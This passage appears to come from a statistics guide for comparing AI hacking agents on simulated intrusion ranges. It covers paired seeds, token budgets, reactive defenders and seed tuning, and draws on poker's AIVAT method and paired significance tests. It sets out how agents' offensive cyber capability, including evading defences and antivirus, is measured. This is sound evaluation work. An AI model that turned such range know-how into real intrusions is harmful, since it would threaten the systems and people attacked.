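Suppose agents A and B have 20 runs each, all done one after another, and worsening conditions lower the score by 0.1 steps with each new run. If A takes the first 20 places and B the last 20, B runs 20 places later on average and scores 2 steps lower as a result. Alternating the agents, with A always first, reduces B's disadvantage to 0.1 steps. If each agent goes first in half the pairs, the bias from this steady decline cancels out.

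The order of the runs in each pair should be random, so that it doesn't systematically follow a daily pattern in server load. Tossing a coin for each pair is risky when there are few pairs. With ten pairs, there is an 11% chance that one of the two agents goes first at least eight times. It's better to give each agent exactly five first places and shuffle them. With three or more agents, the evaluator can run all of them on one seed in random order before moving to the next seed.

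Runs on a range can take hours, so even consecutive runs may take place under different conditions. Starting both runs in a pair at the same time on separate, equally powerful machines solves this, as long as the runs don't share a limit on requests to the model provider.

Interleaving can't cancel an update that affects only one model. If A's provider changes the model halfway through the study, half the pairs test the old version and half test the new one. But the evaluator can still compare A's lead over B before and after the change, which wouldn't be possible if all of A's runs came before the update and all of B's came after it.

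Evaluators need a rule for failed runs before they see any scores. *SWE-Residual* does not count a zero caused by an infrastructure error as a failed attempt. In a paired design, a replacement run should start from the same state as the original, and as soon as possible. If it is delayed by weeks, rerunning both agents is safer.

### Agents that remember earlier tasks

Some scaffolds deliberately carry over notes from one task to the next, so task order can affect an agent's results. Both agents in a pair need the same order, because what an agent learns in an early task may help it in later ones. The order should vary between pairs, because a single order might suit one agent better.

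There are 24 ways to order four tasks. A Latin square uses four of them, arranged so that each task appears once in every position. Here the tasks are W, X, Y and Z:

| Pair | First task | Second task | Third task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

Both agents in pair 1 start with empty notes and work through the tasks in the order W, X, Z, Y. They do not share notes with each other or with later pairs. Across the four pairs, each task comes first once and last once, so no task benefits more than another from a late position.

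In this square, each task also comes immediately after every other task exactly once. Not every Latin square does this. In the simpler square WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, each task still takes every position once, but X comes immediately after W in three of the four orders. If an agent learns how to solve X by working on W, that learning has too much influence on the result.

The square doesn't balance longer histories. For example, W never comes exactly two places before Y. The square doesn't balance seeds either. If each order has its own seed, an evaluator has to repeat the square on new seeds to tell whether an agent did well because of the order or the seed. The evaluator also has to decide separately which agent runs first in each pair, perhaps choosing A for two of the four.

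Notes from the first task may affect the other three, so the 32 runs in the four pairs don't provide 16 independent differences between the agents. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating such a connected series as one unit, which leaves four differences, one per pair. These measure how the agents compare over a series of four tasks, not how either would do on X with empty notes.

### Matching the budgets

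Two agents with the same number of steps may use very different numbers of tokens. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code with the same step and time limits. Opus averaged 40.0 and DeepSeek 20.0 in a column labelled "Cost (M)", which probably means millions of tokens. Time does not explain most of the gap, because runs averaged 92 minutes for Opus and 81 for DeepSeek.

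Later steps can use far more tokens than early ones because agents resend a history that keeps growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converted published limits into tokens by measuring how many its own agents had used when they reached each limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, 250 turns corresponded to about 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 per turn.

Larger token budgets raise success rates. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about 5 points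 per doubling, an agent with twice its rival's budget could lead by 5 points even if the two were equally skilled.

The choice of budget matters even when both agents have the same one, because newer models gained more from extra tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On "The Last Ones", three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one. A small budget would hide part of the difference between such models. The paper recommends comparing models at the same budgets, over a large range of budgets.

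One run can replace separate runs at smaller budgets if the software records how many tokens the agent has used when it completes each step. For example, a run of up to 100 million tokens also shows the score at 10 million. The evaluator can then calculate the difference within a pair at every budget in between. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knew it had a smaller budget might have worked differently.

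It helps to choose one limit that will normally end a run and set the others high enough that they are rarely reached. Otherwise the step limit might stop one agent and the time limit the other. A token limit is sensible for comparing capability, although models split text into tokens differently and the price per token varies. If the question is what an attacker could do for $100 or in two hours, a limit on money or time is better.

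### Reusing the same seeds

With a fixed list of seeds, an evaluator can run each new release on seeds 1 to 20 and compare its results with last month's without rerunning the old agent. But reusing old results gives up the protection against changing conditions that comes from running pairs close together, and developers can tune their agents to those 20 seeds.

A developer can tune a scaffold to the seeds without trying to cheat. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good scaffold versions once on each of the 20 seeds and keeps the one with the highest average. In the running illustration, the variance of a version's score on a seed is 4 from how well the seed suits it plus 12 from sampling noise. The winner's average will typically be about 1.4 steps above its true level. If the developer reruns the winner on the same seeds, about a quarter of that advantage, or 0.34 steps, remains because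 those seeds suit it. The advantage disappears on new seeds.

Direct tuning can have a larger effect. After reading failed runs, a developer might add an instruction to search the backup server early. The instruction may be good general advice, or it may help only because useful passwords happened to be there on several of the 20 seeds. Either way, a better score on the old list shows only that the agent improved on those seeds, while Δ was supposed to describe the whole population of layouts.

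To keep developers from tuning their agents to the test layouts, evaluators usually give them one list of seeds for building and testing and keep another secret for the final comparison. The secret seeds should be large random numbers, because if the range's program is public, anyone can guess seeds like 21 to 40 and generate the layouts. Publishing only average scores also reveals less about those layouts than publishing results and transcripts for each seed.

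A held-out seed list becomes less reliable as developers use its results to choose between versions, so the evaluator has to replace it from time to time. Both the old and the new agent then have to run on the new seeds to preserve the pairing. Keeping half the old seeds and replacing the rest reduces the number of reruns. If a new release beats the old one by 4 steps on the retained seeds but by only 1 on the fresh ones, tuning to the retained seeds is a likely explanation, although with few seeds the difference could also be due to chance.

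Hand-built ranges are harder to replace, but automatic construction may make replacing them easier. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that combines separate vulnerable environments into larger networks. It has produced 1,148 validated ranges from 287 attack chains, an average of four per chain. An evaluator should hold out whole chains, because a developer could learn much of a secret range's route from a public range built from the same chain.

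## Ranges that respond to the agent

Most of the range events described so far follow a timetable set by the seed. Some ranges also have a reactive defender, which is a program, model or person that changes the range in response to what the agent does. Two agents then face different conditions partly because they behaved differently.

When a range responds to the agent, two agents' runs can still form a valid pair if both start from the same state and neither affects the other. Pairing full runs is impossible when the evaluator can't reproduce the starting state, as with a live internet service, or can't keep the runs apart, as when the two agents attack each other. On some ranges, the runs form a valid pair but share so little randomness that pairing barely reduces the variance of the comparison.

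### Fading correlation, unmatched events and interference

The mildest problem is that the correlation weakens as the two runs diverge. Suppose the mail server fails at minute 40 in both runs. A still needs it to reach the next machine and loses 20 minutes, while B has already moved on and loses no time. The rate limits in Sakib's simulated back office can have the same effect.

As the correlation ρ between the paired scores fades, the estimate of Δ becomes less precise but stays unbiased. The average of A − B equals A's average minus B's average whether or not the scores are correlated, because the correlation affects only the variance. If ρ falls to zero, the pair is as precise as two runs on separate seeds.

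Sometimes an event in one run has no counterpart in the other. For example, A sets off an alarm on the backup server, and the defender has to decide whether to lock an account, but B never goes near that server, so its run has no matching decision to hold fixed. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a vaccine saves someone who later has children, and the random events in the children's lives have no counterpart in the run where the parent died.

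Unmatched events don't bias the comparison either, because their draws add independent noise. But because of them, an evaluator can't tell from a single pair whether B would have got past the alarm on that seed, and can only compare the two agents on average over many seeds.

Interference is a more serious problem. It occurs when one run changes the other's environment, for instance when both agents use the same login server and A's failed attempts lock the account that B needs. B's score then depends on which agent it runs beside, so μ_B(s) no longer has a single value. Like carryover, interference can bias the result, and running more pairs doesn't remove that bias.

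### A defender that ejects intruders at random

Suppose a defender ejects the intruder with probability 0.2 each time the intruder triggers an alert. Agent A triggers five alerts in a full run and agent B triggers two. A survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and B with probability 0.8², or 0.64. If survival scores 1 and ejection scores 0, the true difference in mean score, A minus B, is about −0.312.

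If the evaluator keys each draw to the alert number, the defender uses the same random number for the first alert in both runs, and likewise for each later alert. A can survive only if it gets past the first two alerts, and in that case B survives too. The probability that both survive is therefore 0.328, compared with 0.328 × 0.64 = 0.210 if the draws were separate. The covariance is the difference, 0.118, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives a ρ of about 0.52.

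| Draws the two runs share | Chance that both survive | ρ | Variance of the difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of B's alerts match alerts of A's | 0.328 | 0.52 | 0.215 | 52% |
| One of B's alerts matches one of A's | 0.262 | 0.23 | 0.346 | 23% |
| None, because the defender has no seed | 0.210 | 0 | 0.451 | 0% |

The average difference is −0.312 in every row. When all the draws are keyed to the alert number, 40 pairs are as precise as 84 separate runs per agent. When the defender is unseeded, sharing the layout doesn't improve precision, because the layout doesn't affect survival in this example.

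The middle row could occur if the key also included the machine that raised the alert and the agents had set off alerts on only one machine in common. Keying to the alert number finds more matches, but it treats the defender's first decision as the same event wherever it happens. That is reasonable if all alerts are equally likely to lead to ejection. If a noisy scan leads to ejection half the time and a failed login only 5% of the time, numbering each kind of alert separately would match the events better.

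In a real comparison, the variance of the difference would fall by less than 52%. If an agent that avoids ejection completes the range only half the time, for reasons unrelated to the defender, ρ for the completion scores falls to 0.17 and the variance falls by only 17%. The correlation also depends on how differently the agents behave. If A caused 20 alerts instead of five, the defender would eject it in 99% of runs, and ρ for survival would be 0.08.

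### What a pair can share

The table grades the parts of a range by how much of their behaviour two runs can have in common.

| Part of the range | What both runs can share | What they can't share | Scope for pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that change only when the agent acts | The starting state and every rule | Small differences in timing | Full |
| Scheduled events | The starting state and the timetable | How far each agent has got when an event occurs | Full, but the correlation may fade |
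| Rule-based defender with random choices | The starting state, the rules and the keyed draws | Draws for alerts that only one agent causes | Good with keyed draws |
| Language-model defender | The starting state, the model version and its instructions | Most of its choices after the first alert | Little beyond the starting state |
| Human defender | The starting state and perhaps the same person | The person's choices, and what they remember from earlier runs | The starting state only |
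| Live or shared service that nobody can reset | The time of day, if the runs are simultaneous | The state of the service | None for that part, with a risk of interference |

A single range can contain several of these. For example, AgentCyberRange's periodic host restarts are scheduled events. Liu and colleagues list keeping access through a restart as a skill for only one of the eight ranges, and evading defences as a skill for four.

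Some of the ranges also run antivirus software, which reacts to the agent by blocking suspicious files. Antivirus that works from fixed rules needs no seed, because it gives the same verdict on the same file in both runs. The evaluator only has to give both copies of the range the same version of the rules. When the antivirus deleted a file, agents could often change the file and quickly regain access, an ability the range is partly meant to measure.

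On one range, a monitoring program quarantines suspicious files, watches running programs and outgoing connections, and stops anything it classifies as malicious. This program can also be the same in both runs, but it may respond more slowly on a busy host.

An AI agent that acts as a security operator in selected ranges is the hardest of AgentCyberRange's defenders to pair. It watches for signs such as repeated failed logins and noisy scans, and reacts to them. Liu and colleagues do not specify the model behind this defender or a seed for it, so anyone comparing agents on those ranges should treat its choices as noise that the runs do not share.

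Fixing the sampler's seed would help only a little with a language-model defender. Its prompt records what the intruder did, so the prompts in the two runs differ from the first alert onward. An evaluator who builds the defender can separate its judgement from its randomness. The model could rate each alert from 0 to 10, and a program could convert the rating into a probability of ejection and use a keyed draw to decide whether to eject the intruder. Such a defender is simpler than one that types its own commands, but it still responds to each agent's behaviour.

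A human defender who has already faced agent A knows the network by the time agent B arrives. To avoid this, each defender can face the two agents on different layouts, with half of the defenders facing A first. Comparing the agents within each defender then removes differences in skill between defenders, but not variation in the choices they make during a run. With six defenders, the sample size is six, however many runs each one plays.

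AgentCyberRange's instructions also let agents install additional software from public repositories during the run. These repositories are live services that no reset covers, so two agents may get different versions of the same tool. Using a local copy of the repositories, frozen on one date, would make them part of the starting state.

### Contests between agents

In an attack-and-defence contest, each team defends its own machine while attacking the other team's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had two agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend.

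Both teams started with identical vulnerable machines, but their results still interfere because whether team 1 gets into team 2's machine depends on how quickly team 2 repairs it.

This study used the same model for all the agents and compared attacking with defending. If the teams used different models, the match results alone would not show which model was better at attacking. Suppose model A gets into model B's machine in 40% of matches and B gets into A's in 20%. A may be the better attacker, or B the worse defender. To find out which, an evaluator could have both models attack machines protected by the same third defender, in separate runs.

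Interference also complicates the analysis of the 23 matches. In the 46 team results, the attacking agent gained access 28.3% of the time and the defending agent repaired at least one weakness 54.3% of the time. Balassone and colleagues recognised that these results were paired but used Fisher's exact test, which assumes independence, and obtained a p-value of 0.019. They describe this choice as conservative.

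The analysis is conservative only if attack and defence tend to succeed in the same matches. They could, because an obvious weakness is easy both to exploit and to repair. But a repaired machine is also harder to enter, which makes them less likely to succeed together. Two teams working on the same machine probably have similar results, so the 46 results contain less information than 46 independent ones would. It is safer to treat each match as one observation, which leaves 23.

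The apparent advantage for defence disappeared under stricter definitions of successful defence. The defending agents repaired a weakness and kept every service available in 23.9% of the results. They met both conditions and also kept the intruder out in only 15.2%.

### Shared draws and recorded defenders

Replaying a recording of a defender's actions is unrealistic because real defenders don't follow a script. This objection to pairing doesn't apply to keyed draws, which predetermine the defender's random draws but not its actions.

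With keyed draws, the defender still responds to the agent. An agent that causes no alerts never triggers a decision. For each alert, the random number is below 0.2 on a fifth of the seeds, so A still survives 32.8% of its runs and B 64%. Sakib states the general property for shared fault schedules, which do not change the distribution of conditions in any single run. Sharing the draws affects only how the two runs relate to each other, which neither agent can observe.

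The objection does apply if an evaluator uses only one seed, because no real defender always ejects the intruder at exactly the third alert.

A recorded defender doesn't respond to the agent. Suppose an evaluator records the defender during A's runs and replays each recording against B. The defender ejected A in 67% of those runs, at the minute when A caused the fatal alert. The replay ejects B at the same minute, even if B has done nothing suspicious, so B's survival rate falls from 64% to 33%. The two survival scores are then perfectly correlated and the measured difference is zero, although B's survival rate against a live defender is 31 points higher than A's. A high ρ therefore doesn't prove that a pair is sound.

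An evaluator can safely replay recordings of events that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as office traffic, software updates and planned restarts. A defender's actions depend on the agent's, so the evaluator should save the defender's program and random seed and rerun the program against each agent.

### Starting both agents from the middle of a run

When full runs have too little in common, an evaluator can pair only the last part. The evaluator saves a snapshot partway through one run and starts both agents from copies of it. The agents then have the same machines, footholds and defender's records, and luck in the earlier steps no longer adds to the difference between them. The evaluator can also do more of these shorter runs on the same budget.

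A comparison from a snapshot estimates only how much further A would get than B from that state, which A may rarely reach. In an invented example, A reaches the internal network in 80% of its runs and completes the range in 25% of those. B reaches it in only 30% of its runs but completes the range in half of those. A therefore has the higher completion rate over full runs (20% to 15%), even though B has the higher rate from a snapshot of the internal network (50% to 25%).

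These figures assume that the state is equally useful whichever agent produced it. But a snapshot of A's run contains the accounts A took over, the tools A installed and the alerts A caused. A may find it easier to continue from there because the state reflects how A tends to work. Using equal numbers of snapshots from A's and B's runs prevents the comparison from relying on only one agent's habits. Snapshots could also come from a third agent or a scripted intrusion.

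The evaluator also has to decide what each agent knows at the start. If only A received the notes it wrote, it would have an advantage over B. Even if both agents received them, the notes might suit A's scaffold better. A neutral summary from the evaluator, listing the machines and passwords obtained so far, is probably fairest.

The snapshot has to include a language-model defender's stored conversation, or the restored defender will have no record of the alerts it has already received. If the defender is human, no snapshot can restore what they knew when it was taken.

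Snapshots take the place of seeds here, so if the aim is to describe a variety of situations, new snapshots add more precision than repeated runs from the same snapshot.

### Blocking by range

Even if the agents' runs can share only the choice of range, comparing the agents within each range, which is called blocking, reduces the standard error. In another invented example, two agents each make three runs on eight ranges. The variance of average scores across ranges is 40, and the variance of repeated runs on one range is 12. If each range is equally hard for both agents, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 12/24), or 1.0 step. An analyst who treats the 24 runs per agent as unrelated would calculate it as √(2 × 52/24), or 2.1 steps.

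Blocking by range doesn't require seeds or control over the defender. Liu and colleagues ran all six systems on all eight ranges, so their design already allows it, and the ranges differ enough in difficulty to make it worthwhile.

Missing runs can unbalance the comparison. If most of the Claude Opus 4.7 refusals that Liu and colleagues dropped came on hard ranges, the average of the remaining runs would overstate Opus's performance. Averaging each agent's runs within each range before comparing agents avoids this, as long as every agent completed at least one run on every range.

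### Subtracting measured luck

Another approach is to run the agents separately, measure how lucky each run was and adjust its score. The quantity that measures luck is called a control variate. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (w − ω).

Here w is the measured luck, ω is its known average, and c is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. The variance of the adjusted score is

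Var(score) + c²Var(w) − 2c × Cov(score, w).

Setting c to Cov(score, w)/Var(w) minimizes the variance, multiplying it by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the score and the luck w. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 25%, and one of 0.9 by 81%.

For example, suppose a range's mail server is down for 12 minutes on average and, based on earlier runs, each additional minute seems to reduce the number of steps an agent completes by about 0.1. An agent that completed 15 steps despite 22 minutes of downtime would get an adjusted score of 16.

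The measure used for adjustment has to reflect luck and not skill. On the range with the ejecting defender, the number of alerts would be a bad choice because each agent causes its own alerts, so adjusting for them would compensate a noisy agent for its own mistakes. A better measure is the number of ejections minus 0.2 times the number of alerts. Each alert leads to ejection with probability 0.2, so this measure averages zero for every agent, however many alerts it causes.

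Suppose the evaluator adds half of this measure to the survival score (c = −0.5). If the defender ejects B at the first alert, the measure is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the adjusted score is 0.4. If B survives both alerts, the measure is −0.4 and the score falls from 1 to 0.8. The last column of the table uses a more refined adjustment.

| B's run | Probability | Survival score | After the simple adjustment | After the refined adjustment |
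|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejected at the first alert | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Ejected at the second alert | 0.16 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Survives both alerts | 0.64 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Variance | | 0.230 | 0.046 | 0 |

Making the same adjustment for A reduces the variance of the difference from 0.451 to 0.073, compared with 0.215 for shared draws. The evaluator only has to know the probability of ejection and record the alerts. The agents don't have to share any draws, and the defender doesn't need a seed.

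The refined adjustment corrects for how much each piece of luck changed B's chance of surviving the run. Before the first alert, that chance is 0.64. Getting past the first alert raises it to 0.8, so the evaluator subtracts 0.16. Getting past the second raises it from 0.8 to 1, so the evaluator subtracts 0.2. A run that survives both alerts therefore scores 1 − 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.64. If the defender ejects B at the first alert, its chance drops from 0.64 to 0, so the evaluator adds 0.64 to the run's score of 0.

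### How AIVAT removes luck from poker

Poker researchers developed this refined adjustment because luck with the cards can hide a large difference in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands, which professionals regard as a huge margin, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

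AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, uses a value function, u, which estimates how much a player will win from any position. At each random event, the method adds the average of u over everything that could have happened and subtracts u for what did happen:

correction = Σ p(a)u(a) − u(observed outcome).

The sum covers all possible outcomes a, and p(a) is the probability of each. The observed outcome is drawn with the same probabilities, so u(observed outcome) equals the sum on average and the correction averages zero. A poor value function u leaves more noise, or even adds some, but it can't bias the result toward either player as long as it is fixed in advance.

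An earlier method, MIVAT, applied such corrections only to the cards. Good poker players also randomise their decisions, so AIVAT adds corrections for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It then averages over the private cards that this player might have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever of them the player held, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy.

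Burch and colleagues tested these methods on Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, and on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The table shows the standard deviation of the result per hand, in chips.

| Game and players | Chips won | Corrected for cards only (MIVAT) | AIVAT with one player's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, both using the strategy behind the value function | 3.51 | 2.33 | 0.006 |
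| Leduc, against an opponent that calls or raises at random | 5.76 | 4.41 | 1.44 |
| No-limit hold'em, two copies of a weak strategy | 25.96 | 21.29 | 8.10 |
| No-limit hold'em, the weak strategy against a stronger one | 26.31 | 21.55 | 8.30 |

In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by about 90%, but correcting for the cards alone reduces it by only about 33%. Most of the gain comes from knowing a player's strategy. The quality of the value function also matters. In the Leduc games against the random opponent, knowing both strategies gave a higher standard deviation (1.78) than knowing one (1.44), because the value function did not fit the way the opponent played.

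In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) applied the method to language models. They analysed 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em played by 15 configurations of language-model agents against fixed opponents, using raw and corrected results from the platform that ran the games. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 24 to 86 across the configurations, with a median of 54. This is the closest evidence that subtracting luck works for language-model agents, although a hand of poker has far fewer possible actions than an intrusion.

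The number of hands saved by correcting the results depends on the evaluator's stopping rule. With an approximate rule and a target precision of one big blind, the evaluator needed 74 times as many hands using raw results as using corrected ones. But the rule's false-positive rate on the corrected results averaged 12.4% instead of the intended 5%. With a rule designed to give an exact guarantee, the evaluator needed only 1.37 times as many hands using raw results, because that rule's precision was limited by the largest amount a player could win or lose in a hand rather than by the typical amount.

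An evaluator can misuse AIVAT by choosing the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this with 10,000 published hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus. When they tuned the value function to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, every player, human or machine, appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players consider a tenth of a big blind per hand immense, and the players can't all win because one player's winnings are another's losses.

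Kim and Sandholm then tuned the value function to produce whatever conclusion they wanted. One version gave overwhelming evidence that Pluribus had lost, with a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of −95. Another version, applied to the same hands, gave a t-statistic of 93, indicating that Pluribus had won. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before seeing the data.

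Li and colleagues make an exception that lets the value function keep learning during an evaluation, as long as the correction for each game uses only data from earlier games. The evaluator also has to know the probabilities just before each random event and decide, before seeing the outcome, whether to correct for it.

### What AIVAT would need on a range

The same method would work on an intrusion range if the evaluator could supply two things. The first is the probability of every possible outcome of each random event the method corrects for. A simulator with a rule-based defender can record these probabilities as it draws the outcomes. The probabilities of a human defender's choices are unknown, so the method can't correct for those choices. A language-model defender assigns probabilities to its tokens, but it has too many possible replies to average over unless it chooses from a short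 list of actions.

The other requirement is a value function that estimates the final score from the state of a run. It could be as simple as a table, built from older agents' runs, of the average number of steps completed from each milestone with a given number of tokens left. The evaluator also has to apply it to events that didn't happen, for example to estimate what A would probably have scored if the defender had ejected it at the third alert.

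Correcting for the agent's own choices would be much harder. Even if the evaluator could see the model's token probabilities, the value function would have to estimate how each possible next token affects an intrusion that may last for millions more tokens. So on a range, AIVAT would probably reduce to its weaker predecessor, which corrects only for the environment.

In the running illustration, each run has a variance of 25 steps squared, so the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 50. Shared seeds reduce this to 32, and a perfect correction for the environment would reduce it to 24. The correction can do better than pairing because it also removes the variance from drawing a seed that suits one agent in particular. But a perfect correction would require knowing how well each agent does on each seed, which is close to what the evaluation is meant to measure. With a realistic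 value function, the correction could easily reduce the variance less than pairing does.

A simpler method works for a defender that only ejects intruders. The range records each alert but lets the run continue, and the evaluator multiplies the credit for each later step by 0.8 for every alert that came before it. An agent that completes the range after two alerts gets 0.64 of a completion, which is the average over all the defender's possible random draws, so luck with the defender doesn't affect the score. The method requires that an alert that doesn't lead to ejection has no effect the agent could notice, and it uses more tokens because no run ends early.

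## Analysing paired runs

The evaluator starts with a table of scores that has one row per seed. For each seed, the evaluator first averages each agent's repeated runs, then subtracts B's average from A's. The rest of the analysis uses only these differences, one per seed. In this invented example, two agents each made two runs on each of six seeds, scored in steps completed.

| Seed | A's runs | B's runs | A's mean minus B's mean |
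|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 18 | 11, 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 9, 11 | 10, 12 | −1 |
| 3 | 20, 22 | 15, 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 13, 15 | 9, 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 18, 24 | 17, 19 | 3 |
| 6 | 12, 14 | 6, 10 | 5 |

The mean difference is 3 steps. The six differences have a standard deviation of 2.28, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.93.

### Intervals and sign flips

The paired t interval is the mean difference plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 2.57 with six seeds, 2.26 with ten and 2.09 with twenty. It is larger for small samples because they give a poorer estimate of the standard deviation. Here the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 steps. Comparing the two columns of seed averages without pairing them would give an interval from −2.2 to 8.2.

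The t interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. Six values are too few to check this, and range scores often don't follow a bell curve because many runs get stuck at the same step.

The sign-flip permutation test avoids this assumption. If the two agents were equally good on every seed, swapping their labels on any seed would not change the distribution of results, so a difference of 4 would be as likely as −4. Six differences have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of signs. The test counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 18. The four that do are the observed combination, the one with all six differences positive, and those two with every sign reversed. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625, compared with 0.023 from the t-test on the same data.

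The smallest two-sided p a sign-flip test can give with n seeds is 2/2ⁿ. With six seeds, p could not have gone below 2/64, or 0.031, even if A had won on all of them. With five, the minimum is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, however large A's lead is.

A sign-flip test has to keep repeated runs of a task together. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests coding agents on 200 pairs of tasks, with three runs under each condition. It averages the three runs, then swaps complete sets of runs within a pair. Flipping single runs would treat three attempts at one task as three separate tasks.

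*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates many combinations of data and method for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For graded scores, it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like the sign-flip test but replaces each difference with its rank by size. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for the six-seed example. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but a range comparison with fewer than 15 seeds depends heavily on its assumptions.

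Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. A bootstrap redraws the seeds with replacement thousands of times and measures how much the average varies. In the simulations, these intervals were nearly always too narrow, and on paired yes-or-no results no variant reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items. Bootstraps are still common in agent benchmarks. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, uses one on 84 tasks. The simulations covered artificial data and ordinary benchmark results, so it is unknown how badly a bootstrap would do on range scores.

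### Comparing full completions

Suppose two agents each run once on the same 20 seeds, and the score is whether an agent completes the whole range. Each seed then has one of four outcomes: both agents complete the range, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

| | B completes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A completes | 6 | 5 |
| A fails | 1 | 8 |

A completes 11 and B completes 7. McNemar's exact test uses only the six seeds on which the agents disagree. If they were equally good, each of those seeds would be a fair coin toss. A split of 5 to 1 or worse, in either direction, has 14 chances in 64, so p is about 0.22. Fisher's test, which compares 11 of 20 with 7 of 20 and ignores the pairing, gives 0.34. (McNemar's test is also what the sign-flip test becomes when every difference is 1, 0 or −1.)

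Neither value shows which agent is better. With six disagreements, only a 6 to 0 split would bring the p-value below 0.05, so the experiment was unlikely to produce a clear answer. The results don't suggest that the agents are equal either. Bonett and Price's interval method, which Arawjo recommends for paired yes-or-no data, adds one imaginary seed to each kind of disagreement before calculating. For this table, the interval runs from B ahead by 6 percentage points to A ahead by 42.

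Arawjo also prefers the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, because the standard version is overcautious in small samples. Here the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.125. An evaluator has to choose the version before seeing the results, since anyone choosing afterwards will tend to favour the smaller p-value.

If the true rates matched this table, detecting the 20-point gap 80% of the time would take about 57 seeds with pairing, or about 96 runs per agent without it. The exact test would need somewhat more, and graded scores usually need fewer. *UserSWE* (2026) tests eleven coding agents on 72 tasks with simulated users. It draws the users' behaviour from a seed and freezes it before any agent runs. Its LDPR measure separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents, while task resolution separated only 5.

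McNemar's test needs exactly one result per agent on each seed. With several runs per seed, the evaluator can take the difference between the two agents' completion rates on each seed and apply the sign-flip test to these differences.

### What counts as one observation

Every test so far assumes that the differences are independent. Choosing the wrong unit of analysis breaks that assumption and makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose that, in a single run each, A reaches step 20 of "The Last Ones" and B reaches step 12. A completed eight steps that B didn't, and B completed none that A didn't. McNemar's test on the steps gives p = 0.008. But the steps form a chain, so the eight differences amount to one observation.

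Treating repeats as independent is a milder version of the same error. In the six-seed example, pairing individual runs and treating them as 12 independent differences would give an interval of 1.4 to 4.6 steps instead of 0.6 to 5.4. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the correlation between trials of the same task was 0.48, so three trials of one task give about as much information about an agent's average as 1.5 trials on separate tasks.

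Grouping doesn't always matter. In *OpenGameEval*, tasks set in the same game place had an average correlation of zero, so treating them as independent did no harm. An evaluator can only find out whether grouping matters by measuring the correlation.

*RangeFactory* provides the largest example on intrusion ranges. Each of its 287 attack chains is a sequence of three vulnerable machines. The team placed each chain in four networks, with roughly 7, 12, 31 and 50 machines visible to the agent. Four models attempted each range once per condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. The table gives the results for runs in which the agents knew the target services and their published vulnerabilities.

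| Model | Completed the chain | 95% bound, grouped by chain | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.7% | 47.7% to 63.7% | 14.5 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.2% | 33.2% to 49.2% | 5.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 28.2% to 44.2% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.5% | 15.5% to 31.5% | |

The *RangeFactory* paper states that the four networks built around one chain are matched observations, not independent attacks. It therefore averages each model's four results on each chain, which leaves 287 units. Treating all 1,148 ranges as independent would have halved the width of the bounds.

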